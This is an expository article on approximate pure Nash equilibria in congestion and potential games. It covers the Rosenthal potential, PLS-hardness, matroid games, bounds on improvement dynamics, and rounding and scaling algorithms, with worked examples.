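# Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Potential and Congestion Games

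## Congestion games, potential functions and approximate equilibria

A congestion game models competition for shared resources. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the road segments on a route to work, and incurs a cost for each one that depends on how many players picked it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that every one of them has a pure Nash equilibrium, a state in which each player chooses one strategy without randomizing and no player can lower its cost by switching alone. Many games have no such state. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, the loser could always have won by showing the other side, so no pair of choices is stable.

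Rosenthal's theorem guarantees an equilibrium but gives no fast way to find one. In large games, finding one can be as hard as any problem in the class of local search problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Computer scientists have therefore studied approximate equilibria, in which a driver, for example, stays on a route unless another would shorten the trip by more than some fixed factor. Every exact equilibrium meets this weaker requirement, and usually other states do too. For some classes of games, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium quickly, although nobody knows how to find an exact one quickly. For others, the weaker requirement does not make the search easier.

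### The model and its potential

A congestion game has n players and m resources. Each player i has a set of strategies, and each strategy is a nonempty set of resources. A state s consists of one strategy s_i for every player. The load of resource r in state s, written ℓ_r(s), is the number of players whose strategy contains r. Each resource has a cost function c_r, where c_r(k) is what every user of r pays when k players use it. Player i's cost is the sum over its own resources:

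C_i(s) = Σ c_r(ℓ_r(s)), summed over the resources r in s_i.

The cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. This cost may rise with the number of users, as in traffic, or fall, as when people split a fixed bill. A congestion game is a network congestion game if the resources are the edges of a directed graph and each player can choose any path from its origin to its destination. A game is symmetric if all players have the same strategy set.

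Rosenthal's proof rests on one function of the state, now known as the Rosenthal potential:

Φ(s) = Σ [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + ... + c_r(ℓ_r(s))], summed over all resources r.

If the players arrive one at a time and each incurs the costs at the time it arrives, Φ is the sum of the costs they incur, regardless of the order in which they arrive.

Suppose now that player i switches, and that this turns s into s'. On each resource it leaves, Φ loses its last term c_r(ℓ_r(s)), which is what i was paying there; on each resource it joins, Φ gains the term c_r(ℓ_r(s) + 1), which is what i now pays there. Nothing else in Φ changes, so

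Φ(s') − Φ(s) = C_i(s') − C_i(s).

The argument holds for cost functions of any shape. It does not account for how the switch changes the other players' costs, which may rise or fall by any amount.

Every switch that helps the player who makes it lowers Φ, and the game has finitely many states, so any sequence of such switches must end. It can end only at a state where no player has a helpful switch, which is an equilibrium. The pure equilibria are exactly the local minima of Φ, meaning the states where no single player's switch lowers Φ.

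For example, three drivers might each choose between road a, which has a delay of 2k when k drivers use it, and road b, which has a delay of 3k.

| Drivers on a, on b | Cost to each on a | Cost to each on b | Φ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |
| 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 11 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 | 14 |
| 0, 3 | – | 9 | 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 | 27 |

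With all three drivers on road a, each has cost 6. If one moves to b, that driver's cost falls to 3 and Φ falls by the same amount, from 12 to 9. At loads (2, 1) no driver gains by moving, because a driver on a has cost 4 and would have cost 6 on b, while the driver on b has cost 3 and would have cost 6 on a. Loads (1, 2) are not an equilibrium, because a driver on b can move to a and reduce their cost from 6 to 4, which lowers Φ from 11 to 9. Φ differs from the total cost in every row. The same state minimizes both here, but this need not hold in general.

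### Potential games

A game is a potential game if some function of the state changes by exactly a player's change in cost whenever that player alone switches strategy. Congestion games are potential games by the identity above. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse, that every finite potential game is a congestion game up to relabelling its strategies.

The converse can be proved by constructing the congestion game directly. When player i changes strategy, C_i and Φ change by the same amount, so the difference D_i = C_i − Φ depends only on the other players' strategies. Player i's cost is therefore Φ + D_i, where Φ is common to all players. The construction represents Φ with one resource for each state t, which player i uses whenever it plays its strategy in t. All n players use this resource only in state t, so it costs Φ(t) at load n and nothing at lower loads. The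 construction represents D_i with one resource for each combination u of the other players' strategies. Player i always uses this resource, and every other player uses it unless that player plays its strategy in u. The load is 1 exactly when the others play u, so the resource costs D_i(u) at load 1 and nothing at higher loads. Each player's total cost is then the same as in the original game, though some resources may need negative costs. The construction needs at least as many resources as the game has states, and the number of states grows exponentially with n. The theorem therefore shows that the two classes have the same structure, but it does not turn a short description of a potential game into a short description of a congestion game.

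### How hard it is to find an exact equilibrium

The obvious way to find a pure Nash equilibrium is to start from any state and let players make improving switches until none remains. This always works, but it may take a very long time, because a game with a short description can have an enormous potential and each switch may lower that potential by as little as 1. For example, a cost of about 2^100 can be written in about 100 bits.

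David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class PLS, for "polynomial local search", in 1988 to capture problems of this kind. A problem in PLS asks for a solution that no neighbouring solution beats. It must have three algorithms whose running times are polynomial in the length of the input. One produces a starting solution, another computes the value of any given solution, and the third either finds a better neighbour of a given solution or confirms that there is none. Finding a pure equilibrium fits this description if the solutions are the states, the value is Φ, and two states are neighbours when they differ in one player's strategy. In a network game a player may have exponentially many paths, but a shortest-path computation still finds the player's best response, which is the lowest-cost strategy given what the others do.

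A problem A in PLS reduces to a problem B in PLS if polynomial-time procedures translate every instance of A into an instance of B and translate local optima of B back into local optima of A. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem in the class reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would yield one for every problem in PLS, and most researchers believe none exists.

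Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Their reduction for general games starts from a problem with true/false variables and weighted clauses of three variables each. A clause fails if its three variables all have the same value, and the task is to find an assignment where flipping any one variable would not reduce the total weight of failed clauses. In the corresponding game, every variable is a player, and every clause of weight w becomes two resources, each with cost 0 for up to two users and w for three. Each player chooses between using the first resource of every clause that contains its variable and using the second resource of each of those clauses. If a clause fails, its three players all use the same resource, which adds w to Φ; otherwise the clause adds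 nothing. Φ therefore equals the total weight of the failed clauses. Flipping a variable corresponds to its player switching strategies, so the equilibria are exactly the local optima.

The reduction also carries over known results on the length of local searches, so some games have starting states from which every sequence of improving switches takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. This holds whether or not PLS problems can be solved in polynomial time.

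Giving all players the same strategies does not by itself make an equilibrium easier to find. Fabrikant and colleagues turn an asymmetric game into a symmetric one by adding an extra resource to all of player i's strategies and then letting every player choose from everyone's strategies. The extra resource has zero cost for one user and a very large cost for two. In an equilibrium, exactly one player therefore uses a strategy from each original set, which gives an equilibrium of the asymmetric game. Finding an equilibrium is also PLS-complete in network games where players have different origins and destinations. The original proof is long and intricate, but Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, gave a much simpler one that also covers undirected networks. The problem remains hard with linear costs, as Giannakopoulos (2024)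 notes in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*.

Any local minimum of Φ is an equilibrium, including the global minimum, but the global minimum is even harder to find. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025) proved in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* that finding it is NP-hard when costs never fall with load and strategies may contain three resources, even in symmetric games. In asymmetric games, the problem is NP-hard even when strategies contain at most two resources.

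Another way to relax the problem is to allow mixed equilibria, which assign each player a probability distribution over its strategies. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that finding one in network games with linear costs is complete for CLS, a subclass of PLS. This is still a hardness result, and mixed equilibria lack the definite choice of strategy that makes pure equilibria attractive.

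### Games that need no relaxation

An exact equilibrium is easy to compute in two well-studied classes. One is symmetric network games whose costs never fall with load. Fabrikant and colleagues find the global minimum of Φ in these games by computing a min-cost flow, the lowest-cost way to send a given number of units through a network. They replace each edge e with n parallel copies of capacity one, where the j-th copy costs c_e(j). Because costs never fall, the lowest-cost way to send k units across e is to use the first k copies. This costs c_e(1) + ... + c_e(k), which is exactly what e contributes to Φ. A min-cost flow of n units from the common origin to the common destination splits into n paths, one per player.

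This computation is centralized, and players acting on their own cannot always match its speed. Ackermann and colleagues constructed symmetric network games with starting states from which every sequence of best responses takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

In the other class, where each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, the players can reach an equilibrium on their own. A matroid is a family of "independent" sets with two properties: every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is smaller than another, adding some new element from the larger one to the smaller one leaves it independent. The largest independent sets, the bases, all have the same size, called the rank. The single roads in the three-driver game are the bases of a matroid of rank 1, and the spanning trees of a connected graph are also the bases of a matroid.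 Ackermann and colleagues showed that the players reach an equilibrium after at most n² · m · rank best responses, which is 18 for the three drivers.

Their proof replaces each cost with its position in an increasing list of all the values c_r(k), of which there are at most n · m. When a player in a matroid game moves to a best response, the resources it drops can be paired with those it takes up so that no exchange raises its cost and at least one lowers it. These comparisons depend only on order, so the move is also an improvement when positions replace costs. The potential computed from positions has at most n · rank terms, each at most n · m, and every best response lowers it by at least 1. This gives the bound, regardless of the size of the original costs.

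Ackermann and colleagues also proved that this approach does not extend beyond matroids. If a condition on the players' individual strategy sets rules out exponentially long best-response sequences, those sets must be the bases of matroids once strategies that are never worth playing are removed. A central algorithm can still compute equilibria in other classes, such as network games in which the players share only an origin. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) extends the polynomial-time results for symmetric network games and symmetric matroid games to perfect equilibria, which remain sensible when players occasionally choose by mistake.

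### Approximate equilibria

For a number α ≥ 1, a state s is an α-approximate equilibrium if

C_i(s) ≤ α · C_i(s') for every player i and every state s' that i can reach by switching alone.

When α = 1, this is the definition of an exact equilibrium. An α-move is a switch that cuts the player's cost by more than a factor of α. Every exact equilibrium is also α-approximate, so Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that α-approximate equilibria exist for every α. In the three-driver game, the loads (1, 2) form a 1.5-approximate equilibrium, because a driver on b has cost 6 and could reduce it to 4 by switching. With everyone on a, a driver can reduce their cost from 6 to 3, so that state is an α-approximate equilibrium only when α ≥ 2. With everyone on b, α must be at least 9/2.

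In an additive δ-equilibrium, no player can lower their cost by more than δ by switching. The loads (1, 2) are an additive 2-equilibrium. If all costs are multiplied by ten, the same state needs δ = 20, but its factor is still 1.5. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, prefer the factor because they study ratios between total costs and want a definition that doesn't depend on the choice of unit. The drawback is that a trivial saving can produce a large factor. A player who could lower their cost from 0.02 to 0.01 has a factor of 2, even though an additive tolerance of 0.01 would allow this.

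Papers also differ in how they write the multiplicative condition. Christodoulou and colleagues use α = 1 + ε. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, require C_i(s') ≥ (1 − ε) · C_i(s), which means α = 1/(1 − ε). The loads (1, 2) have ε = 1/2 under the first convention and ε = 1/3 under the second. The difference between the two factors is negligible at ε = 0.01, but as ε approaches 1, 1/(1 − ε) grows without bound while 1 + ε approaches 2.

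Tolerance can also change the players' total cost. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, studied games with infinitely many tiny players and polynomial costs of degree d. They proved that, for small ε, the total cost of a (1+ε)-approximate equilibrium is higher or lower than that of an exact one by a fraction of at most about √(dε). On series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, the difference is only of order ε for a fixed maximum path length. In one of their examples, every driver accepts a route about 1 per cent slower than the fastest available, and travel times are 9 per cent lower than in the exact equilibrium.

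The best computational result one can hope for is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which takes a game and any ε > 0 and returns a (1+ε)-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the length of the game's description and 1/ε. Tightening the tolerance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent then multiplies the running time by at most roughly a fixed power of ten. An algorithm whose running time grows like n^(1/ε) is not an FPTAS. A constant-factor algorithm is weaker, since it guarantees only one particular α. In general congestion games, finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-hard for every constant α, so one cannot expect even a constant-factor algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

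Equilibria are local minima of Φ, but a state whose potential is nearly minimal need not be an approximate equilibrium. As Fabrikant and colleagues warn, a good approximation of the potential need not be a good approximation of each player's cost. Suppose the three drivers' costs are in the millions, so that Φ is 9,000,000 at their equilibrium, and add a fourth player who chooses between two private resources costing 1 and 100. If the fourth player picks the expensive one, Φ is only about a thousandth of one per cent above its minimum, yet that player's cost is a hundred times what it could be. The size of a player's cost also affects how much an improving switch lowers Φ. An α-move by a player with cost C lowers Φ by more than (1 − 1/α) · C, which is a sizeable share of the potential when C is large and a negligible share when C is small.

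## When improvement moves end in polynomial time

The simplest way to compute an approximate equilibrium is to run the search for an exact one and ignore small improvements. Starting from any state, players make (1+ε)-moves one at a time until no player has one. Every move lowers Φ, so the procedure always ends, and the final state is a (1+ε)-approximate equilibrium.

Suppose the three drivers all start on road b, where each has cost 9. The first to move to road a then has cost 2, and the two who remain on b have cost 6 each. With ε = 0.5 the procedure stops here, because switching to road a would cut a driver's cost from 6 to 4, a factor of exactly 1.5. With ε = 0.1 one of the two moves, and the procedure ends at the exact equilibrium with loads (2, 1).

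The running time is the number of moves multiplied by the time it takes to find each one. Finding a move is easy when the game's description lists every strategy, since a computer can add up the resource costs of each player's alternatives. In a network game, one shortest-path computation per player is enough. To test player i, give each edge e the length c_e(ℓ_e(s)) if i's current path uses e, and c_e(ℓ_e(s) + 1) if it doesn't. The length of any path is then the cost i would have on it, so the shortest path is a best response. If i's current cost is more than 1+ε times that length, switching to the shortest path is a (1+ε)-move. Otherwise i has no such move. At most n shortest-path computations are therefore enough to find a move or confirm that the current state is an approximate equilibrium.

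### Counting the moves

Let c_min and c_max be the smallest and largest values of c_r(k) over all resources and loads, and assume c_min > 0. Giannakopoulos bounds the number of moves by comparing the smallest decrease in Φ that a move can cause with the largest possible value of Φ.

A (1+ε)-move by a player with cost C lowers Φ by more than ε/(1+ε) · C. Every strategy contains at least one resource, which means that C is at least c_min. Each move therefore lowers Φ by more than ε/(1+ε) · c_min. Φ itself is a sum over m resources with at most n terms each, and no term exceeds c_max, so Φ is at most n · m · c_max. It also never becomes negative. Dividing the two quantities gives

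number of moves < (1 + 1/ε) · n · m · c_max / c_min.

The bound holds for every starting state and every order of moves, so the players need no coordinator to decide who moves next. A player who moves need not choose its best response, as long as its saving is large enough.

With 10 players, 20 resources and ε = 0.1, the factor in front of the cost ratio is 11 · 10 · 20 = 2,200. If the largest cost is 100 times the smallest, the procedure ends in fewer than 220,000 moves, which a laptop can handle easily. If the ratio is 2^50, the bound is about 2.5 · 10^18 moves, and a computer making a billion moves per second could need almost 80 years.

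An additive tolerance gives a similar bound without c_min. In the lecture slides *Congestion Games*, Roth (2025) considers players who move only when they save at least a fixed amount δ. Each move then lowers Φ by at least δ, so the process ends after at most n · m · c_max / δ moves. If δ is 1 per cent of c_max, this is 20,000 moves in the example, whatever the size of the costs. The drawback is that the tolerance doesn't constrain players whose costs are small compared with δ. With c_max = 2^50, a player could have a cost of a trillion and an alternative costing 1, and the state would still qualify as an approximate equilibrium, because 1 per cent of 2^50 is about 11 trillion.

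To get a multiplicative guarantee for every player from an additive one, δ has to be as small as ε · c_min. A player who can save at most ε · c_min has a cost at most 1+ε times that of any alternative, since every alternative costs at least c_min. Roth's bound then becomes n · m · c_max / (ε · c_min), which again depends on the cost ratio c_max / c_min.

### Why costs written in binary break the scheme

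An FPTAS must run in time polynomial in the length of the input, and a number's length grows only with the logarithm of its size. The 10-player game has 200 cost values. At 51 bits each, enough for costs up to 2^50, they take up less than 1.3 kilobytes. Adding a bit to each value lengthens the input by about 2 per cent but can double the cost ratio, and with it the bound on the number of moves. Running times like this, polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their length, are called pseudo-polynomial.

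The improvement procedure is therefore an FPTAS for any class of games in which c_max/c_min is at most a polynomial in the input size, provided that players' moves are easy to find. If every resource has cost k when k players use it, the ratio is n, and the 10-player game ends in fewer than 22,000 moves. If every resource has cost k³, the ratio is n³ and the bound is 2.2 million. The shape of the cost functions does not bound the ratio by itself, though. Linear costs a_r · k with coefficients a_r ranging from 1 to 2^50 again give a ratio of at least 2^50.

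When the costs are whole numbers and c_max itself is polynomial, the tolerance is unnecessary. Every improving move then lowers Φ by at least 1, so the players reach an exact equilibrium after at most n · m · c_max moves. The tolerance helps when the costs lie within a narrow range but differ from one another by tiny fractions. For example, in the clause game that Fabrikant and colleagues constructed, both of a player's strategies contain the same number of resources. Adding a constant K to every cost therefore raises the cost of both strategies equally and doesn't change the exact equilibria. If K is the largest clause weight, every cost lies between K and 2K. Finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete, but the improvement procedure finds a (1+ε)-approximate one in fewer than 2 · (1 + 1/ε) · n · m moves.

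This speed comes partly from the padding. Costs now differ by at most a factor of 2, so every state of the padded game is already a 2-approximate equilibrium. Chien and Sinclair add constants to the costs of the same game in a related argument, and they warn that approximate equilibria of the modified game may have little relation to those of the original.

### Games with few resources

A second bound does not depend on the costs. Φ depends only on the loads of the resources. Each of the m loads is a whole number from 0 to n, so there are at most (n+1)^m load profiles. Every improving switch strictly lowers Φ, so no profile can occur twice, and the players must stop after fewer than (n+1)^m moves. This holds even with ε = 0, so it also bounds the number of moves to an exact equilibrium.

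With 100 players and 3 resources, there are 101³ load profiles, or about a million, however many digits the costs have. In the game with 10 players and 20 resources, the count is 11^20, or about 6.7 · 10^20, which is worse than the other bound even at a cost ratio of 2^50. The load count is useful when many players share very few resources.

*Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Skopalik, 2008) uses the same argument to show that an exact equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time for any constant number of resources. The exponent in the running time is the number of resources, and the paper leaves open whether there is an algorithm with a fixed exponent of n. Giannakopoulos uses both bounds to analyse games with randomly perturbed costs.

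### Games with few players

Limiting the number of players instead of resources makes little difference to the bound with c_max/c_min, which still grows with the size of the costs. This growth doesn't matter if the game's description lists every strategy. Three players with 100 strategies each have only a million states, and an improving sequence never revisits a state, so it ends within a million moves. The growth can matter when a game has a short description but very large strategy sets. A 20-by-20-block grid of one-way streets has only 840 street segments, but about 138 billion routes lead from one corner to the opposite one, so three drivers crossing it have more than 10^33 states.

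Ackermann and Skopalik proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a restricted network congestion game is PLS-complete for any constant number of players from three up. In these games, some players may not use certain edges, as when a city bars trucks from narrow roads. Ackermann and Skopalik could not settle the question for ordinary network games with a constant number of players, where everyone may use every edge.

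Their reduction starts from the clause problem that Fabrikant and colleagues used, but with two variables in each clause instead of three. One player, the bit player, chooses a path that encodes the current assignment and one proposed change. The other two, the clause players, travel through a small subnetwork for each clause, where their routes reproduce the values of its two variables. If the values are equal, all three players meet on an edge whose cost is proportional to the clause's weight. The network contains two copies of the clauses, one for the current assignment and one for the assignment after the proposed change. If the change is an improvement, the bit player can lower its cost by moving to a path that swaps the copies' roles.

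The reduction needs costs of four sizes, each far larger than the next. Large costs force the clause players to represent the current assignment correctly, and tiny ones make them keep the other copy up to date. The tiny costs matter only if players respond to every saving. Under a tolerance of 1 per cent, a clause player that already incurs the cost of a failed clause has no reason to move to save a cost thousands of times smaller, so the other copy can fall out of date. The reduction therefore does not carry over to approximate equilibria.

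In fact, approximate equilibria of these games are easy to find. Chakraborty and Khanna (2009), in *Nash Dynamics in Constant Player and Bounded Jump Congestion Games*, proved that the improvement procedure is an FPTAS for congestion games with a constant number of players. Let the costs be positive whole numbers that never fall with load, and let ε be at most 1. With k players and a starting state s, every sequence of (1+ε)-moves ends after at most

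(2k · ln Φ(s) / ε)^(2k) moves.

The bound depends on the size of the costs only through the logarithm of Φ, which is proportional to the number of digits. For fixed k, the bound is therefore polynomial in the input length and in 1/ε. The theorem bounds only the number of moves, so an FPTAS also needs a polynomial-time way to find a (1+ε)-move or confirm that none exists. A shortest-path computation does this in network games, including restricted ones once the edges a player may not use are deleted.

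### Why the sequences are short

Improvement sequences can be long because players with small costs can make many moves while Φ barely changes. Chakraborty and Khanna prove by induction on the number of players that this cannot go on for long before the player with the largest cost moves.

With one player, Φ is that player's cost. Each move divides it by more than 1+ε, and it never falls below 1, so if the initial cost is Φ₀, there are at most ln Φ₀ / ln(1+ε) moves, which is at most 2 · ln Φ₀ / ε when ε ≤ 1.

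Let C be the largest cost among the k players in the current state. A resource r with load ℓ contributes ℓ · c_r(ℓ) to the players' total cost and c_r(1) + ... + c_r(ℓ) to Φ. No term of that sum exceeds c_r(ℓ), so the total cost is at least Φ, and C is at least Φ/k.

While p does not move, the other k−1 players are playing a smaller game. In this game, each resource r that p uses costs c_r(j+1) when j of them use it, because p uses it too. The smaller game has a potential no larger than Φ, and by induction its players can make only a limited number of (1+ε)-moves. After those moves, either the whole process has ended or p moves.

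It remains to show that Φ is substantially lower once p has moved. If p still has cost C when it moves, the move lowers Φ by more than ε/(1+ε) · C. But other players may have left p's resources in the meantime, so that p's cost has already fallen to a smaller C'. By a lemma of Chien and Sinclair, if a player's cost falls while it stays put, Φ falls by at least ε/(1+ε) times as much.

To see why, consider the first player to leave each resource r in p's strategy whose load has dropped. Just before that player left, r had at least its original load, so the player's cost on r was at least r's original cost. The player's (1+ε)-move lowered Φ by more than ε/(1+ε) times its total cost before the move, which includes its cost on any of p's other resources that it left at the same time. Summed over these moves, the decrease in Φ is therefore more than ε/(1+ε) times the fall in p's cost.

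Φ therefore falls by at least ε/(1+ε) · (C − C') before p moves, and p's own move lowers it by more than ε/(1+ε) · C'. The total decrease is more than ε/(1+ε) · C. Since C ≥ Φ/k and ε ≤ 1, this is at least ε/(2k) · Φ.

The whole sequence thus divides into phases, each of which ends when the player who had the largest cost at its start moves. Every complete phase shrinks Φ by a factor of at least 1 + ε/(2k), so there can be at most about (2k/ε) · ln Φ of them. If A(k) is the largest possible number of moves with k players, a slightly generous count gives

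A(k) ≤ (4k/ε) · ln Φ · (A(k−1) + 1).

Each additional player therefore multiplies the bound by a polynomial factor. The formula in the theorem follows from this recursion but is much looser. The table compares all three bounds for three players, 20 resources, ε = 0.1, a smallest cost of 1 and the maximum starting potential of 60 · c_max.

| Largest cost | Bound with c_max/c_min | Recursion for A(3) | Formula in the theorem |
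|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66,000 | 1.3 · 10^8 | 2.0 · 10^16 |
| 2^50 | 7.4 · 10^17 | 1.1 · 10^10 | 1.6 · 10^20 |
| 2^100 | 8.4 · 10^32 | 7.6 · 10^10 | 7.3 · 10^21 |

The bound with c_max/c_min is by far the best of the three when costs are small, but it becomes useless when they are very large. The recursion's bound grows by a factor of only about 7 when the number of digits doubles. All three are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict how long a typical run takes.

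Chakraborty and Khanna point out that mixed equilibria of arbitrary games, even with two players, have no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt. The theorem holds for congestion games because a single potential function falls by exactly what a player saves with each move.

The number of players is in the exponent, so the bound is of little use once that number grows with the input. With ten players the exponent is 20. Even the recursion, applied to costs up to 2^50, multiplies ten factors that are mostly in the thousands. A better analysis of the same procedure could not remove this dependence in general, because some games with many players have exponentially long sequences of α-moves.

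## Rounding and scaling the potential

Players take a long time to reach an equilibrium when many of their improving moves barely lower the potential Φ. Rounding the costs beforehand ensures that every improving move lowers the potential by at least the rounding unit. The additive error from rounding is easy to bound, but the multiplicative error is much harder.

### Rounding to a fixed unit

Choose a unit q > 0 and replace every cost c_r(k) with the next multiple of q:

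c'_r(k) = q · ⌈c_r(k) / q⌉,

where ⌈x⌉ is the smallest whole number that is at least x. This gives a congestion game with the same players and strategies, in which each cost exceeds the original by less than q. Write C'_i for player i's cost in this rounded game and Φ' for its Rosenthal potential. The players make improving moves in the rounded game until they reach an exact equilibrium s.

If player i could switch and turn s into s', then

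C_i(s) ≤ C'_i(s) ≤ C'_i(s') ≤ C_i(s') + m · q.

The first inequality holds because rounding up never lowers a cost, and the second because s is an equilibrium of the rounded game. The third holds because i's new strategy contains at most m resources, and rounding raises the cost of each by less than q. The state s is therefore an additive mq-equilibrium of the original game.

In the three-driver game, road a costs 2, 4 or 6 and road b costs 3, 6 or 9 when one, two or three drivers use it. With q = 6, road a costs 6 at every load, and road b costs 6, 6 or 12. It is now an equilibrium for all three drivers to take road a, because each driver's cost is 6 and would still be 6 on road b. In the original game, one of them could lower their cost by 3 by moving to road b, which is within the tolerance.

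If all costs lie between 0 and 1 and the target is an additive δ-equilibrium, setting q = δ/m is enough. In units of q, the rounded costs are whole numbers no larger than ⌈m/δ⌉, so by the earlier bound for whole-number costs there are at most n · m · ⌈m/δ⌉ moves, or about n · m²/δ. This is an FPTAS for additive error. If the costs have a different range, dividing them all by c_max first makes δ a fraction of the largest cost.

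With 10 players, 20 resources and δ = 0.01, the bound is 400,000 moves. Under Roth's rule, players ignore savings below δ and need at most 20,000 moves, so rounding does not make the search faster. Rounding is useful because it produces an ordinary congestion game with small whole-number costs. Any algorithm that quickly finds exact equilibria when costs are small can then quickly find additive approximate equilibria, whatever the original costs.

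### From a fixed error to a factor

As with Roth's rule, the additive error must be at most ε · c_min to guarantee every player a factor of 1+ε. The unit must then be q = ε · c_min/m, and the bound on the number of moves becomes about

n · m² · c_max / (ε · c_min).

The cost ratio that made the direct procedure slow is back, with an extra factor of m.

In other local search problems, the same rounding does give an approximation factor. *A Local-Search Algorithm for Steiner Forest* (2017) uses it to look for a set of edges with small total length that connects given pairs of points in a network. Let D be the largest distance between the two points of any pair. The algorithm rounds edge lengths to multiples of εD/|E|, where |E| is the number of edges, so the length of any set of edges changes by at most εD. Every solution connects the most distant pair, so its length is at least D and the error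 is at most an ε fraction of the optimum. This argument only needs the total length to be accurate, whereas in a congestion game every player's own cost has to be accurate, and some of these costs may be a billion times smaller than others.

Giving each player a rounding unit suited to its own costs would not help. Two players on the same resource could then face different rounded costs, and changes in Φ' would no longer match what each of them saves.

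### Rounding to powers of 1+ε

Another idea is to make the rounding error proportional to each cost, by rounding every positive cost up to the next power of 1+ε. Costs then grow by a factor of less than 1+ε, and the chain of inequalities above becomes

C_i(s) ≤ C'_i(s) ≤ C'_i(s') ≤ (1+ε) · C_i(s').

If costs are rounded to powers of 1+ε, every exact equilibrium of the rounded game is a (1+ε)-approximate equilibrium of the original. The rounded game has few distinct costs. For example, if the largest cost is 2^50 times the smallest and ε = 0.1, about 365 powers of 1.1 cover the whole range.

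The potential is a sum of these costs, though, so it can take a huge number of values even when there are few different costs. Suppose there are 51 players, numbered from 0 to 50, and player j chooses between two private resources costing 2^j and 2^(j+1). The game has only 52 different costs, all powers of 2, but its potential takes 2^51 values, because each combination of choices gives a different sum.

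That game is easy because every player moves at most once. The clause game of Fabrikant and colleagues is harder, but a small change turns all its costs into powers of 2. In the original game, each clause has two resources, and each costs nothing until a third player joins and then costs the clause's weight w. The new game replaces each of these with several resources, one for each power 2^j in the binary form of w, that cost 2^j for one or two users and 2^(j+1) for three. A player now pays 2^j more for each such resource it uses than in the original game. Each of a player's two strategies uses one copy of every clause the player belongs to, so the extra amount is the same for both strategies and the improving moves are unchanged.

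Proportional rounding preserves the quality of the equilibria but does not shorten the search for them in this game. Rounding to powers of 2 leaves the game unchanged, as does rounding to powers of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, because every power of 2 is also a power of 2^(1/8). Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore still PLS-complete, and from some starting states every improvement sequence to an equilibrium is still exponentially long.

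In matroid games, the positions of the costs in a sorted list were enough to bound the number of moves, because a player's best response exchanges resources one for one. In general games, a player may exchange one high-cost resource for many low-cost ones, so whether a move lowers the player's cost depends only on the sums.

### The scaling algorithm

A fixed rounding unit is either too coarse for the potential at the end of the search or so fine that the beginning takes too long. *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization* (Orlin, Punnen and Schulz, 2004) solves this by making the unit finer as the value falls. The method applies to local search problems in which each solution is a set of items and its value is the sum of the items' costs. It finds an ε-local optimum, which for a minimization problem is a solution whose value is at most 1+ε times that of any neighbour.

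The Rosenthal potential has the required form. Each pair (r, j) of a resource r and a number j from 1 to n is an item with cost c_r(j), so there are N = n · m items. A state s corresponds to the items (r, 1), ..., (r, ℓ_r(s)) for every resource r, and their total cost is Φ(s). Two states are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. Rounding the items' costs is the same as rounding the costs of the game.

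The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Let K be the potential of the current state, and set q = Kε / (2N(1+ε)).
2. Round every cost up to a multiple of q.
3. Let players make improving moves in the rounded game. If the original potential Φ drops below K/2, return to step 1. If no player has an improving move left, stop.

To see that the final state s is an ε-local optimum, take any neighbour t. Rounding adds less than q to each item, and t selects at most N items, so

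Φ(s) ≤ Φ'(s) ≤ Φ'(t) ≤ Φ(t) + Nq.

The choice of q makes Nq equal to ε/(1+ε) · K/2. The last round ended without a restart, so Φ(s) is at least K/2, and therefore Nq is at most ε/(1+ε) · Φ(s). Substituting this bound gives Φ(s)/(1+ε) ≤ Φ(t), which is the definition of an ε-local optimum.

The number of moves follows from the same quantities. At the start of a round, Φ' is at most K + Nq, and each move lowers it by at least q. One round therefore has at most

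K/q + N = N · (3 + 2/ε)

moves. Every restart means that the potential has fallen by more than half. It starts at no more than n · m · c_max and never falls below n · c_min, because each player uses at least one resource. There are therefore fewer than log₂(m · c_max/c_min) restarts. The cost ratio now appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound grows with the number of digits in the costs and not with their size.

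With 10 players, 20 resources, ε = 0.1 and a cost ratio of 2^50, there are at most 55 rounds of at most 4,600 moves each. The total is therefore at most 253,000 moves, compared with 2.5 · 10^18 for the direct procedure. A cost ratio of 2^100 raises the bound only to 483,000.

Clemente and Prokopyev (2025), in *On Local Search in Bilevel Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, adapt the method to problems where a leader chooses first and the leader's cost also depends on how a follower responds. They round the costs of the leader's variables and the follower's variables to two different units. A move can then lower the total by much less than either unit, so their bound grows with the product of the number of leader variables and the number of follower variables. In their experiments, combining scaling with approximate solutions of the follower's problem was significantly faster than standard local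 search and gave solutions of comparable quality. Scaling alone was not enough, because evaluating each neighbour still required solving the follower's problem exactly. Congestion games avoid this difficulty because evaluating a switch only requires adding up a few costs.

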